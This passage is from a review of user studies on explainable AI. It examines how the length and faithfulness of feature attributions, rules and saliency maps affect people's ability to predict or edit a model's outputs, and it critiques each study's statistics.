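| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in the first two columns.

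People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased for decision trees, but not for the other two models. For those two, the range of operations was narrower, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some people didn't understand the task. Their broader conclusion that accuracy falls with the number of operations therefore relies on comparisons between kinds of model, which also differed in how they looked on the page.

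The logistic regression is the closest of the three to a feature attribution. It had at most five features, and participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for every product and sum, but more than a third still got the wrong answer. The worksheet may have caused some of the errors. Its last step was to compute 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result was above 0.5, which is the same as checking whether the total is positive. Someone reading an attribution could skip that calculation. Still, the result suggests that people may fail to turn a complete list of weights into a correct prediction even when the arithmetic is simple.

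In both studies, a longer explanation generally meant a larger model. Lage and colleagues wrote their rule sets by hand, and each one completely described the program it explained. In the study by Slack and colleagues, the number of operations rose mostly because the models had more inputs or parts, although two cases can also take paths of different lengths through the same decision tree. No explanation in either study left anything out. Like the apartment experiments, these studies measure the burden of reading more, but they can't compare it with the effect of losing faithfulness.

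### Shorter accounts of the same model

Two other studies did keep the model fixed while changing how much of it people saw. The older, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthful each part is) from its completeness (how much of the system it covers). Seventeen people listened to songs picked by a music recommender, which found artists through listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Each participant got one of four sets of printed explanations.

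Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness by showing either a sample of the real trees, a single tree that approximated them, or a tree with just one feature, such as danceability. They varied completeness by adding or removing details such as a flow chart of the whole process, the recommender's confidence in each song, and some of the 15 similar listeners. Soundness and completeness don't correspond exactly to faithfulness and sparsity. For example, the one-feature tree is very sparse and was refitted to the recommender's own outputs, but the researchers count it as unsound rather than incomplete.

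The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting wrong statements about the recommender from right ones. People who saw the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores. The group that saw the one-feature tree with full background information had the second-highest average. Most people in the group with medium soundness and medium completeness scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected that combination to be the best compromise. People who saw the one-feature tree trusted their explanations least, and one couldn't understand why the recommender kept using loudness.

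There were four or five people per version, so these results are only tentative evidence that a simplified explanation works better when people also get an outline of the whole process. Participants also had to describe the recommender, not predict its choices, and some participants in Baer and colleagues' study could do one without the other.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a much larger study, with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. They simply truncated the explanations, using bar charts that showed the 1, 3, 5 or more features with the largest weights, up to 19. The weights came from SHAP, from one of two kinds of linear regression, or from a random number generator. The random weights served as a placebo, to test whether real explanations helped more than fake ones.

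Their task, however, was to choose which of two models would estimate Airbnb prices more accurately, not to predict a price as in forward simulation. Participants saw explanations of both models, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The correct answer was always the New York model because the test listings came from New York.

The number of features had no detectable effect on these choices (log-odds estimate 0.02, 95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.06). If that is the effect of one extra feature, the interval is still consistent with a large difference between 1 feature and 19, such as a rise from 50 to about 75 percent correct. People also did little better than chance overall, so they showed little skill that a better list length could have improved.

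Dinu and colleagues use "sparse" to describe the data. Their "dense" data had 19 numerical features, and their "sparse" data had the same 19 plus eight more, most of them categories encoded as zeros and ones. People with SHAP explanations chose correctly 69.5 percent of the time on the sparse data and 52.6 percent on the dense data. Because the sparse data had more features, this difference is not evidence for short explanations.

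People shown random weights as a placebo also did better on the sparse data, scoring 60.2 percent against 49.5 percent on the dense data. Dinu and colleagues think these participants may have picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, a shortcut that gave the right answer in six of ten sparse examples and five of ten dense ones. SHAP's score on the sparse data was about 20 points above chance but only about 9 points above the placebo, and the smaller figure is the better measure of how much SHAP helped.

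Two studies shortened the explanation of a fixed model, but participants in these studies did not predict the model's output. In the studies where participants did make predictions, the model changed too. Together, the studies make it plausible that short feature lists help people predict a model's output, but they don't establish how much a designer can leave out before the omissions make predictions worse.

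### Ratings, response times and recall

Researchers often attribute such results to cognitive load, but many infer that load from people's mistakes, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. Researchers can measure it more directly by asking people to rate their effort, timing them, or testing what they remember.

Kulesza and colleagues measured workload with ratings, which are easy to collect. They used three questions from the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, on mental demand, effort and frustration. The group with sound but incomplete explanations reported the highest workload, so the shorter explanations weren't easier. However, people who see only one version have nothing to compare it with when they rate it. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person every length and asking for a difficulty rating after each question. The ratings largely followed response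 time, but Lage and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers may dislike slow questions because they lower their hourly pay.

Unchanged load ratings are hard to interpret. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a virtual egg cooker. Explanations made them more successful and reduced the number of attempts they needed, without increasing the load they reported. Perhaps reading the explanations took little effort, or perhaps it took some effort but saved as much by reducing attempts. The researchers compared charts, rules and text but did not vary the number of features.

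Response time doesn't depend on people's judgment of their own effort, but people can take a long time because they are interested as well as because the task is difficult, and those who give up answer quickly. Lage and colleagues therefore analyzed response times only for correct answers. Recall matters most when people have to predict after the explanation is removed, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Each measure has gaps, so it helps to collect several. For example, Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, measured cognitive load, task performance and task time together in 271 prospective physicians.

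### Trading some accuracy for simpler graphs

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure cognitive load so that designers could control it. They started from generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature, and displayed each curve as a line graph. Sparse linear models are simpler because they have only one weight per feature, which the researchers displayed as a bar. Their method, COGAM, produces models in between by smoothing some curves, straightening others and dropping the least informative features.

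The researchers estimate cognitive load by counting "visual chunks". Each stretch of a curve between turning points counts as one chunk, a straight-line graph counts as 1.83, and a bar counts as 0.69. They set these values by timing 305 people as each studied and memorized one of 27 displays.

Surprisingly, a straight line takes more effort than a stretch of curve, which Abdul and colleagues suggest is because people take in several stretches of a curve at once. Their regression points to a problem with counting stretches, though. For a given number of graphs, extra stretches went with slightly shorter reading times, so the number of graphs may matter more than how much they bend. Even after accounting for people's age and how well they remembered the display, the regression left about two-thirds of the variation in reading time (on a log scale) unexplained. The formula may be useful for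 comparing designs on average, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular person will need.

In the main study, each person saw one of three models of Boston house prices. The researchers picked a COGAM model that was about as accurate as the full set of curves and, by their formula, about as easy to read as the bars. This was a favorable case, since on some of their other datasets a simpler display meant a less accurate model. Of the 1,858 people who started, only about one in five passed a graph-reading test. The paper reports 398 participants, but its three groups add up to 381.

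| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading time | Longest for the full curves, similar for COGAM and bars |
| Rated mental effort | No significant difference |
| Redrawing the display from memory | Worst for the full curves, similar for COGAM and bars |
| Matching shapes to feature names | No significant difference |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Worst for bars, better for COGAM, best for the full curves |

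The last row is the closest to counterfactual simulation. With the display back in view, participants had to say how much the price would rise or fall if one feature changed by a given amount. The bars were quick to read and easy to remember, but people who used them gave the least accurate answers. People using a curve could compare two heights, while those using a bar had to multiply, and one participant complained of "doing a large portion of the math". A display can therefore be easy to study but hard to use, which a measure taken during reading won't show.

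Reading time and recall showed differences between the displays that the ratings did not. Average rated effort was 5.77 out of 7, so people may have found every display demanding, and each person saw only one. The paper is also inconsistent about ease of understanding. In its statistical test, the bars were as easy to understand as COGAM and easier than the full curves, but its summary describes the bars as the hardest to understand.

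COGAM doesn't test the trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness either. Each display showed its whole model, and accuracy meant how well that model fitted real house prices, not how well an explanation matched a fixed model. The study also changed the type of graph along with the amount shown. Its results still give reason to doubt that fewer or simpler elements always make prediction easier, especially when they leave the reader with more arithmetic.

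### Showing the details later

A designer can also show a short explanation first and let people open the details. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) tested this with explanations of a model's training data. People who opened the details step by step took in much more content than people who saw only a summary, but reported a similar load. People who got all the details at once didn't consistently write better critiques than the summary group. Participants preferred summaries because the summaries felt comfortable, which the researchers distinguish from being adequate.

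Participants critiqued the data rather than predicting an output. The evidence on cognitive load comes from self-reports, which did not distinguish between the displays in the COGAM study. With attributions, readers must also realize that they need the details before they will open them, and nothing in the three-weight version of the loan table shows that they do.

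## Experiments that vary how correct the explanation is

The experiments on length did not show how a loss of faithfulness affects people's ability to predict a model's output. Baer and colleagues tested this by making the explanation less correct while keeping the amount shown constant.

### Moving the highlight

Each curve in their study had 200 points. The researchers drew a randomly wandering line and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The line had bumps and dips of similar size, so the added feature was hard to find by eye. A colored highlight showed people where to look, and they judged whether the curve formed a peak or a valley there.

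The researchers made the highlight less correct by sliding it left or right. The highlight covered 30 points and was off by 4 or 5 of them at 85 percent correctness, 9 at 70 percent, and 13 or 14 at 55 percent. Its width, colors and visual noise stayed the same, so the study varied faithfulness without changing the amount shown.

The "AI", which was not a trained model, assigned class A whenever the researchers had added a peak, so they knew exactly which region decided each case.

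The 200 participants each saw one level of correctness throughout training and testing. These are their results on the 20 test trials, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Correctness of highlight | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether the less correct highlight lowered accuracy at all and, separately, whether the data ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points or more. A 10-point drop would mean two extra mistakes in 20 trials.

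| Comparison | Drop in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Significant drop |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Significant drop |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Significant drop |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No significant drop, and 10 points ruled out |

### A threshold or a floor

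Baer and colleagues think these results point to a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent correctness, below which further errors make little difference. That is possible, but accuracy may also have fallen steadily until it reached chance. It fell by an estimated 6.6 points when correctness dropped from 100 to 85 percent and 8.1 points when correctness dropped from 85 to 70 percent, which is consistent with a steady decline.

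At 70 percent correctness, people averaged only 4.4 points above guessing. A further drop of 10 points would have put them well below chance, which would normally happen only if the highlights steered people toward the wrong class. The test was therefore almost certain to rule out a drop that large. Accuracy probably stayed flat between 70 and 55 percent correctness because the highlights were already close to useless at 70 percent, not because people can tolerate large errors.

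The comparison between 100 and 85 percent matters more in practice, because real attribution methods could plausibly differ by that much. The study found no significant difference, but it was too small to tell whether a 15 percent error is harmless. The best single estimate is a loss of about a third of the advantage that people with fully correct highlights had over guessing. The 95 percent interval includes no loss at all, but it also includes a loss of 14.8 points, which is more than three-quarters of that advantage.

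This is because people's scores varied more than expected. The researchers planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct highlights. By a rough calculation from the published figures, they would have needed about 125 people per group, instead of 51, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 points.

### Fewer people succeeded

Scores varied so much because people with fully correct highlights tended to do either very well or badly. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others scored near chance. If 45 percent of a group scored 90 percent and the rest guessed, the group would average 68 percent, which is close to the actual average, but almost nobody in it would score near 68 percent.

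At 85 percent correctness, the scores were widely spread but didn't form clear clusters. At 70 and 55 percent, nobody got more than 15 trials right. Less correct highlights seem to have reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Experiments under time pressure show a similar split between people who find a working strategy and people who don't.

Misplaced highlights could have made the rule harder to discover during training and harder to apply during the test. Average accuracy in the fully correct group was clearly above chance by the seventh training trial, but in the other groups it never clearly rose above chance during training. This suggests many people never learned the rule. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley might cope much better with a highlight that was 9 points off, but the study didn't test this.

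Even among the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct highlights, only 12 named the peaks and valleys when asked for the rule. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. At 85 percent correctness, 17 people named the right feature, but only 8 of them got 16 or more trials right. Some of this mismatch between naming the rule and predicting well may come from how the short written answers were scored, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. People who saw misplaced highlights might also accurately describe what the highlight covered and still be scored as wrong about the rule.

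People's ratings of the explanations were also a weak guide to how well they predicted the AI's output. With fully correct highlights, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 on the five questions. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. In the 55 percent group, 37 percent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guesses.

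The lack of correlation in the 55 percent group is unsurprising, because its members barely differed in skill. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and guessing alone would have produced about 11. The 85 percent group is more informative, because its members did differ in skill but their ratings mostly didn't reflect it. With about 50 people per group, though, all of these correlations are imprecise.

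### A shifted highlight is not a shortened list

These results don't show how many features an explanation can leave out. Even if people can cope with 85 percent correctness, it doesn't follow that a designer can drop 15 percent of the weight, because sliding a highlight both hides part of the region that matters and marks a region that doesn't, while truncation only hides features. The three largest weights in the loan table make up 81 percent of the total, ignoring signs, and all three are correct. The closest equivalent to a shifted highlight would be a table that assigned part of income's +4 to something the model ignores, such as the applicant's phone number.

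Neither error is always worse. The table with the phone number would still add up to +1.1, so a reader would correctly predict approval but would be wrong about the effect of a higher income. The truncated table is right about income but adds up to a refusal, so a reader would predict the wrong decision. Refitting partly resembles both errors because it drops some features and credits part of their effect to the ones that remain.

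Because everyone saw a highlight, it is also unclear whether the highlights at 70 and 55 percent were useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments on image explanations, cites a study by Colin and colleagues in which people predicted a model's output less accurately with explanations unrelated to the model than with no explanation.

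### Maps that give away the answer

If errors in explanations are what hold people back, a nearly ideal explanation should help a lot. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this with saliency maps, attributions that highlight the important parts of an image. They used maps from two standard methods and an "oracle" map that they drew by simple rules to make the right answers as clear as possible.

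The 43 participants, who all had some experience with machine learning, did two tasks. In model selection, they mostly judged which of two programs for detecting trains and buses was more likely to be right about an image. The researchers had deliberately trained one of the programs on pictures of cars, vans and trucks instead. In counterfactual simulation, participants predicted whether a program's answer would change when part of the image was blurred.

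| Maps shown | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Oracle, during training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, during training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the oracle groups differed statistically significantly from the group without maps. This surprised Im and colleagues, especially for model selection, where the difference between the two programs' maps always indicated the right answer.

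However, the seven groups had only about six people each. People who had the oracle map in view during the test did 8 points better on one task and 11 points better on the other. For the second task, the published margins of error imply an interval from roughly −5 to +27 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because the margins appear to treat all of a person's answers as independent. The result is inconclusive, like the comparison between 100 and 85 percent in the study by Baer and colleagues, and doesn't show that good maps are useless.

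The researchers drew the oracle to reveal answers, not to show which parts of the image affected the program's output, so it also wasn't a perfectly faithful explanation. In the blurring task, it highlighted a vehicle if the program had detected a train or bus, and otherwise scattered color at random. But participants could already see the program's answer for the original image, so the map gave them little new information.

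People's written comments are perhaps more useful than their scores. One person who saw oracle maps thought a program was looking for "long horizontal smears". In model selection, 42 percent of people with oracle maps mentioned that one program mistook cars or other vehicles for trains and buses, compared with 17 percent of people without maps. But in the blurring task, 83 percent of people without maps noticed that the program never changed its answer after finding no train or bus, compared with 33 percent with oracle maps and 12.5 percent with the standard ones. The groups are tiny, but it's plausible that maps drew people's attention to individual images and away from a simple pattern across them.

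### Right and wrong explanations in joint decisions

Three other experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. In all of them, participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the scores measure whether people got the task right, not whether they could predict the AI. "Correct" here meant only that the explanation fitted the AI's answer or the problem, which doesn't guarantee that it reflected what the model relied on. For example, a text can describe a bird species accurately even if the model relied on the branch the bird sat on.

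Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds with help from an AI that was right half the time. Some participants saw photos of similar birds as explanations. The non-experts in this group identified 49 percent of birds correctly when the photos matched the species the AI had named, and 37 percent when they didn't.

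Matching photos could make a wrong AI answer more convincing to experts. Experts who started with the right answer and then saw the AI give a wrong one kept their answer 57 percent of the time when the photos didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29 percent of the time when they did. If the task had been to predict the AI's answer, the same photos might have helped, since they pointed to that answer.

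In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with advice from an AI that was always right. People scored 92.5 percent when the advice came with correct explanations, 86.0 percent with wrong ones and 87.9 percent with none. The difference between correct and wrong explanations was statistically significant, but wrong explanations weren't significantly worse than none. When people later classified buildings without help, those who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for those who had seen wrong ones. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), although Spitzer and colleagues describe it as lasting harm.

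Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 students logic puzzles along with an AI's answers. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was misleading, students made more mistakes than when both were right, and they weren't significantly less confident. But the misleading explanations seem to have come with different puzzles from the good ones, so some of the difference may reflect harder puzzles.

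## Comparisons of existing attribution methods

Baer and colleagues deliberately damaged their explanations. Other researchers have compared explanations from existing methods to see which ones help people predict a model's output and whether those methods share some property. If methods with better faithfulness scores led to better predictions, designers could choose a method by its score without testing it on people. Most of these comparisons date from 2018 to 2022, and their findings conflict.

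### Highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, trained small neural networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and to identify whether a message came from a Christianity or an atheism newsgroup. Crowdworkers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the network's answer, making about 15,000 guesses in total.

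The highlights came from LIME (with either 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the text), word omission, or a gradient method. Word omission deletes each word in turn and records how much the output changes. The gradient method calculates how fast the output would change if a word counted slightly more. Random highlights served as a placebo.

Nguyen scored faithfulness by deleting words in the order of importance each method gave them until the network changed its answer. Methods that needed fewer deletions were better at finding the words that mattered.

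| Highlights | Words deleted, newsgroups | Words deleted, reviews | Simulation accuracy, newsgroups | Simulation accuracy, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.8% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 53.3% | 19.7% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 25.9% | 6.6% | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| Word omission | 26.6% | 6.4% | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Gradient | 22.3% | 6.4% | 79.0% | 85.1% |

People generally predicted the model's output better with the more faithful methods, but mostly because random highlights were much worse than the rest. The differences among the three best methods were small and inconsistent. On the newsgroup messages, LIME with 500 copies needed twice as many deletions as word omission, yet people did about equally well with both.

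The link was weaker for individual texts. Nguyen's second faithfulness measure is the average drop in the network's confidence as the top ten words are removed one by one. Its correlation with the share of people who guessed correctly ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on film reviews and from −0.16 to 0.34 on newsgroup messages, depending on which answer the network gave and whether it was right. Only five people judged each explanation, so those shares are noisy, which pulls the correlations toward zero.

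An additional experiment gives clearer evidence. Nguyen took the top ten words from the gradient method and replaced some of them with random ones, so that faithfulness fell while the number of highlights stayed the same. These averages are calculated from the published results, and the last row comes from the main experiment:

| Random words among the ten | Simulation accuracy, reviews |
|---|---|
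| 0 | 86% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 8 | 65% |
| 10 | 53% |

Each row is based on 810 guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as more words were wrong, but people still did well with four wrong words out of ten, whereas Baer and colleagues' participants performed close to chance at 70 percent correctness. People can still read the other highlights when one word is wrong, but a shifted highlight obscures their only clue.

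Nguyen also shortened the explanation of a fixed model and asked people to predict that model's output, which the experiments on length had not done. Averaged over the four real methods, accuracy on reviews was 84.8 percent with 10 highlighted words and 83.6 percent with 20. On newsgroup messages, it was 75.3 percent with 10 and 76.4 percent with 20. Halving the number of highlights made almost no difference to accuracy, but this is a weak test of sparsity because people could still read the whole text and had no weights to add up.

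Faithful highlights sometimes misled people. In one film review, the highlighted words included "Quentin", "Clint" and "hair", because the network had learned to associate names like Quentin and Clint with good reviews. Most people wrongly guessed that the network had classified the review as negative. Signed weights would have shown whether each word counted towards a positive or negative classification, but they would also have revealed much of the answer.

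### Rules with a stated scope

In 2018 the team that developed LIME introduced Anchors, which explains an output with a short if-then rule. For a loan model, an anchor might be "if income is above $45,000 and there are no missed payments, the model almost always approves". An anchor is a looser version of a minimal sufficient set, since its conditions make the output very likely but don't guarantee it. Unlike a list of weights, an anchor also makes clear which other cases it covers.

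The team tested both methods on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw one or two explanations and then predicted the model's outputs for new cases, but they could answer "I don't know". These are the results after one explanation:

| Task | Method | Correct, when they answered | Share answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | LIME | 68% | 89% | 28.5 |
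| Income records | Anchors | 100% | 43% | 13.0 |
| Reoffending records | LIME | 98% | 55% | 24.6 |
| Reoffending records | Anchors | 98% | 25% | 14.4 |
| Questions about a first image | LIME | 58% | 72% | 8.6 |
| Questions about a first image | Anchors | 93% | 32% | 5.4 |
| Questions about a second image | LIME | 76% | 54% | 11.1 |
| Questions about a second image | Anchors | 99% | 27% | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster and usually more accurate, but they skipped most of the cases. If students had guessed on the records they skipped and been right half the time, by a rough calculation their overall accuracy on income records would have been 72 percent with one anchor and 66 percent with one LIME explanation. On reoffending records, LIME would have led by 77 percent to 62. With two explanations, the order reverses on both tasks, with LIME ahead by 81 percent to 73 on income and Anchors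 ahead by 71 percent to 64 on reoffending. Anchors seem to have done more to help students recognize when they could predict than to increase the number of cases they could get right. Skipping may also account for some of the time saved, since students can quickly see that a rule doesn't apply.

Sparsity doesn't explain the difference either, since LIME's explanations had at most five terms and the anchors had one to five. Anchors can become long when a case is close to the model's threshold. The anchor for one income record, which listed twelve facts about a person, needed nine conditions.

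Hase and Bansal made people answer every time. Their 32 undergraduates used LIME, Anchors or one of three other kinds of explanation. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes, the prototype method shows a similar known case, and the composite combines all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations:

| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
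|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| Composite | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

The figures in brackets are the margins of the 95 percent intervals. Only LIME on income records had a clear effect (p = 0.014). If none of the methods worked, ten such comparisons would still produce a result at least that strong about one time in eight. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may account for part of the average gain of 3 points. LIME's leads over Anchors and the composite are both well within the margin of error, although its lead over the composite is consistent with the idea that four explanations at once overload people.

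Grouping the results by task shows one more clear effect. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (± 8.6) in counterfactual simulation but not in forward simulation, possibly because people could see the explanation only during the counterfactual task.

One of LIME's failures shows how a short list can leave out the information people need. For a positive film review, LIME gave five words weights below 0.04 and left 0.91 in the starting value. In an edited version with three of those words changed, the model's output became negative, but the weights gave readers no reason to expect this.

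### Predicting and editing

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave 173 people two tasks with hotel reviews. Participants guessed whether a model had labeled a review genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the model less confident in its label without changing the review's opinion of the hotel. The editing task is close to counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it. Participants saw explanations only during training, after each guess.

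One of the models in Arora and colleagues' study was a weighted sum of words, so its own weights explained it completely. People who saw these weights predicted its output correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for people who saw no explanation. A perfectly faithful explanation therefore made no detectable difference to people's accuracy. However, the researchers counted guesses from the whole session, including early ones made before people had seen many explanations, and this would hide part of any benefit.

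The other model was BERT, a much larger neural network for text. Arora and colleagues explained it with LIME, with integrated gradients (which add up gradients between a blank input and the real one), and with the weights of a simple word-based model they trained to imitate BERT. The simple model agreed with BERT on 88 percent of reviews. A final group also saw the simple model's top 20 words for each label.

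| Explanation during training | Simulation accuracy | Test reviews whose label people changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Weights from the imitation, plus 40 key words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the model's label, but the key words more than doubled their success at editing reviews to change it. An incomplete explanation can be enough for editing, because people need to know only a few words that push the model toward the label they want. To predict the label, they have to judge the combined effect of every word in the review.

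The key words were the only explanation that applied to every review. LIME's highlights described one review at a time, and people had to work out for themselves what applied to other reviews. The key words' advantage may come more from this generality than from the shortness of the list, so the result may not show that simplicity matters more than faithfulness.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk to compare six methods for making saliency maps. After a practice session, a quiz and some attention checks, they analyzed 723 people, about 30 for each kind of map on each of three datasets:

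- Huskies and wolves, with a model that relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The model seemed to use fine details such as veins and edges.
- Red foxes and kit foxes, which the model often confused.

For the first and third datasets, the model was right on half of the images shown, so people couldn't do well just by naming the animal.

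In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and the maps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. They could look back at the five examples, so they had less to remember. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw control maps that highlighted whatever was visually striking, regardless of the model.

The researchers scored each method's usefulness by dividing its group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without maps, and combining the three rounds. For example, people with Grad-CAM maps averaged 82 percent on the wolves and people without maps averaged 62 percent, which gives a score of 1.34. A score of 1 means the maps didn't help.

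| Map | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped with the wolves. The gradient method, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly helped with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. This fits an earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), in which participants learned some of the features a network responded to, but this did little to help them predict its output for new images.

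The best method depended on the images. Grad-CAM produces broad, smooth patches, which suit a model that relies on snow. Occlusion covers the image one block at a time and gives similar results. The gradient method scores every pixel separately, so it can pick out the veins of a leaf but shows a patch of snow as scattered dots.

Colin and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict a map's usefulness. Their main measure of faithfulness is how fast the model's score falls as the map's highest-ranked pixels are deleted. It did not predict which maps would help. If anything, more faithful maps were slightly less useful, and two other faithfulness measures did no better. The researchers graph these relationships but don't give correlation coefficients.

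They measured a map's complexity by the size of its compressed image file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on the wolves. The result was inconclusive on the leaves, and no map was useful enough on the foxes for the comparison to mean much. The paper's introduction lists complexity among the measures that predict failures better than faithfulness does, but its discussion says the correlation is too low to explain why the maps failed.

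A third measure, which estimates how similar the highlighted regions of the two kinds of image look to a person, tracked usefulness better. Its correlation with usefulness across the six methods, calculated from the published tables, is −0.97 for the wolves, −0.62 for the leaves and −0.31 for the foxes, or −0.75 when all 18 results are pooled. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked more alike. A map shows which regions affect the model's output but not what about them matters, so highlighting the ears is little use if both kinds of fox have similar ears. Nguyen's participants had a similar problem with the highlighted "Clint", because they could see that the word mattered but not in which direction it changed the output.

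The pooled figure is weak evidence because it partly reflects that the two foxes look alike and the maps of them didn't help. On the wolves, the measure may also capture faithfulness. Maps that correctly highlight the background will show snow for one class and grass for the other, which look very different, while maps that wrongly highlight fur will show similar patches for both.

### Newer comparisons

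A 2025 online experiment found another mismatch between faithfulness scores and usefulness. About 175 people with degrees in information technology saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like outlines. They judged how often an image classifier would be right, and on which images. Guided backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of faithfulness, complexity and other properties, but Grad-CAM was the most useful to people. The researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would help people most. Some measures did correlate with people's performance, but in directions that were hard to interpret.

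The task differed slightly from forward simulation, since people judged whether the classifier would be right rather than which answer it would give. Still, the result agrees with that of Colin and colleagues, even though the participants and some of the methods were different.

Several comparisons from 2026 collected people's opinions of the maps but didn't measure prediction. In *ShapBPT* (2026), people ranked four maps of the same image from most to least helpful, and they seem to have liked the new method's maps for their clear, crisp look. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how sufficient each map was and how much they trusted the model. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which map was clearest and most accurate, and told them to avoid maps so broad that they were uninformative, which favors compact maps. Since Hase and Bansal found no sign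 that ratings predict how accurately people predict a model's output, these studies provide little evidence about which method would help them do so. Other recent comparisons use language models instead of human participants.

### What differs between two methods

Comparisons like these can show which method worked better in a given setting, but they can't easily show why. Replacing a gradient map with a Grad-CAM map simultaneously changes the map's faithfulness, the area it covers, its level of detail and how tidy it looks. If people then predict better, any of those changes could be responsible. Nguyen's experiment with random words avoids this problem because only the choice of words changed.

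There are also too few methods. With six, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so Colin and colleagues could have missed a strong relationship between faithfulness and usefulness on any one dataset. Recruiting more people would make each method's score more precise but would not lower this threshold.

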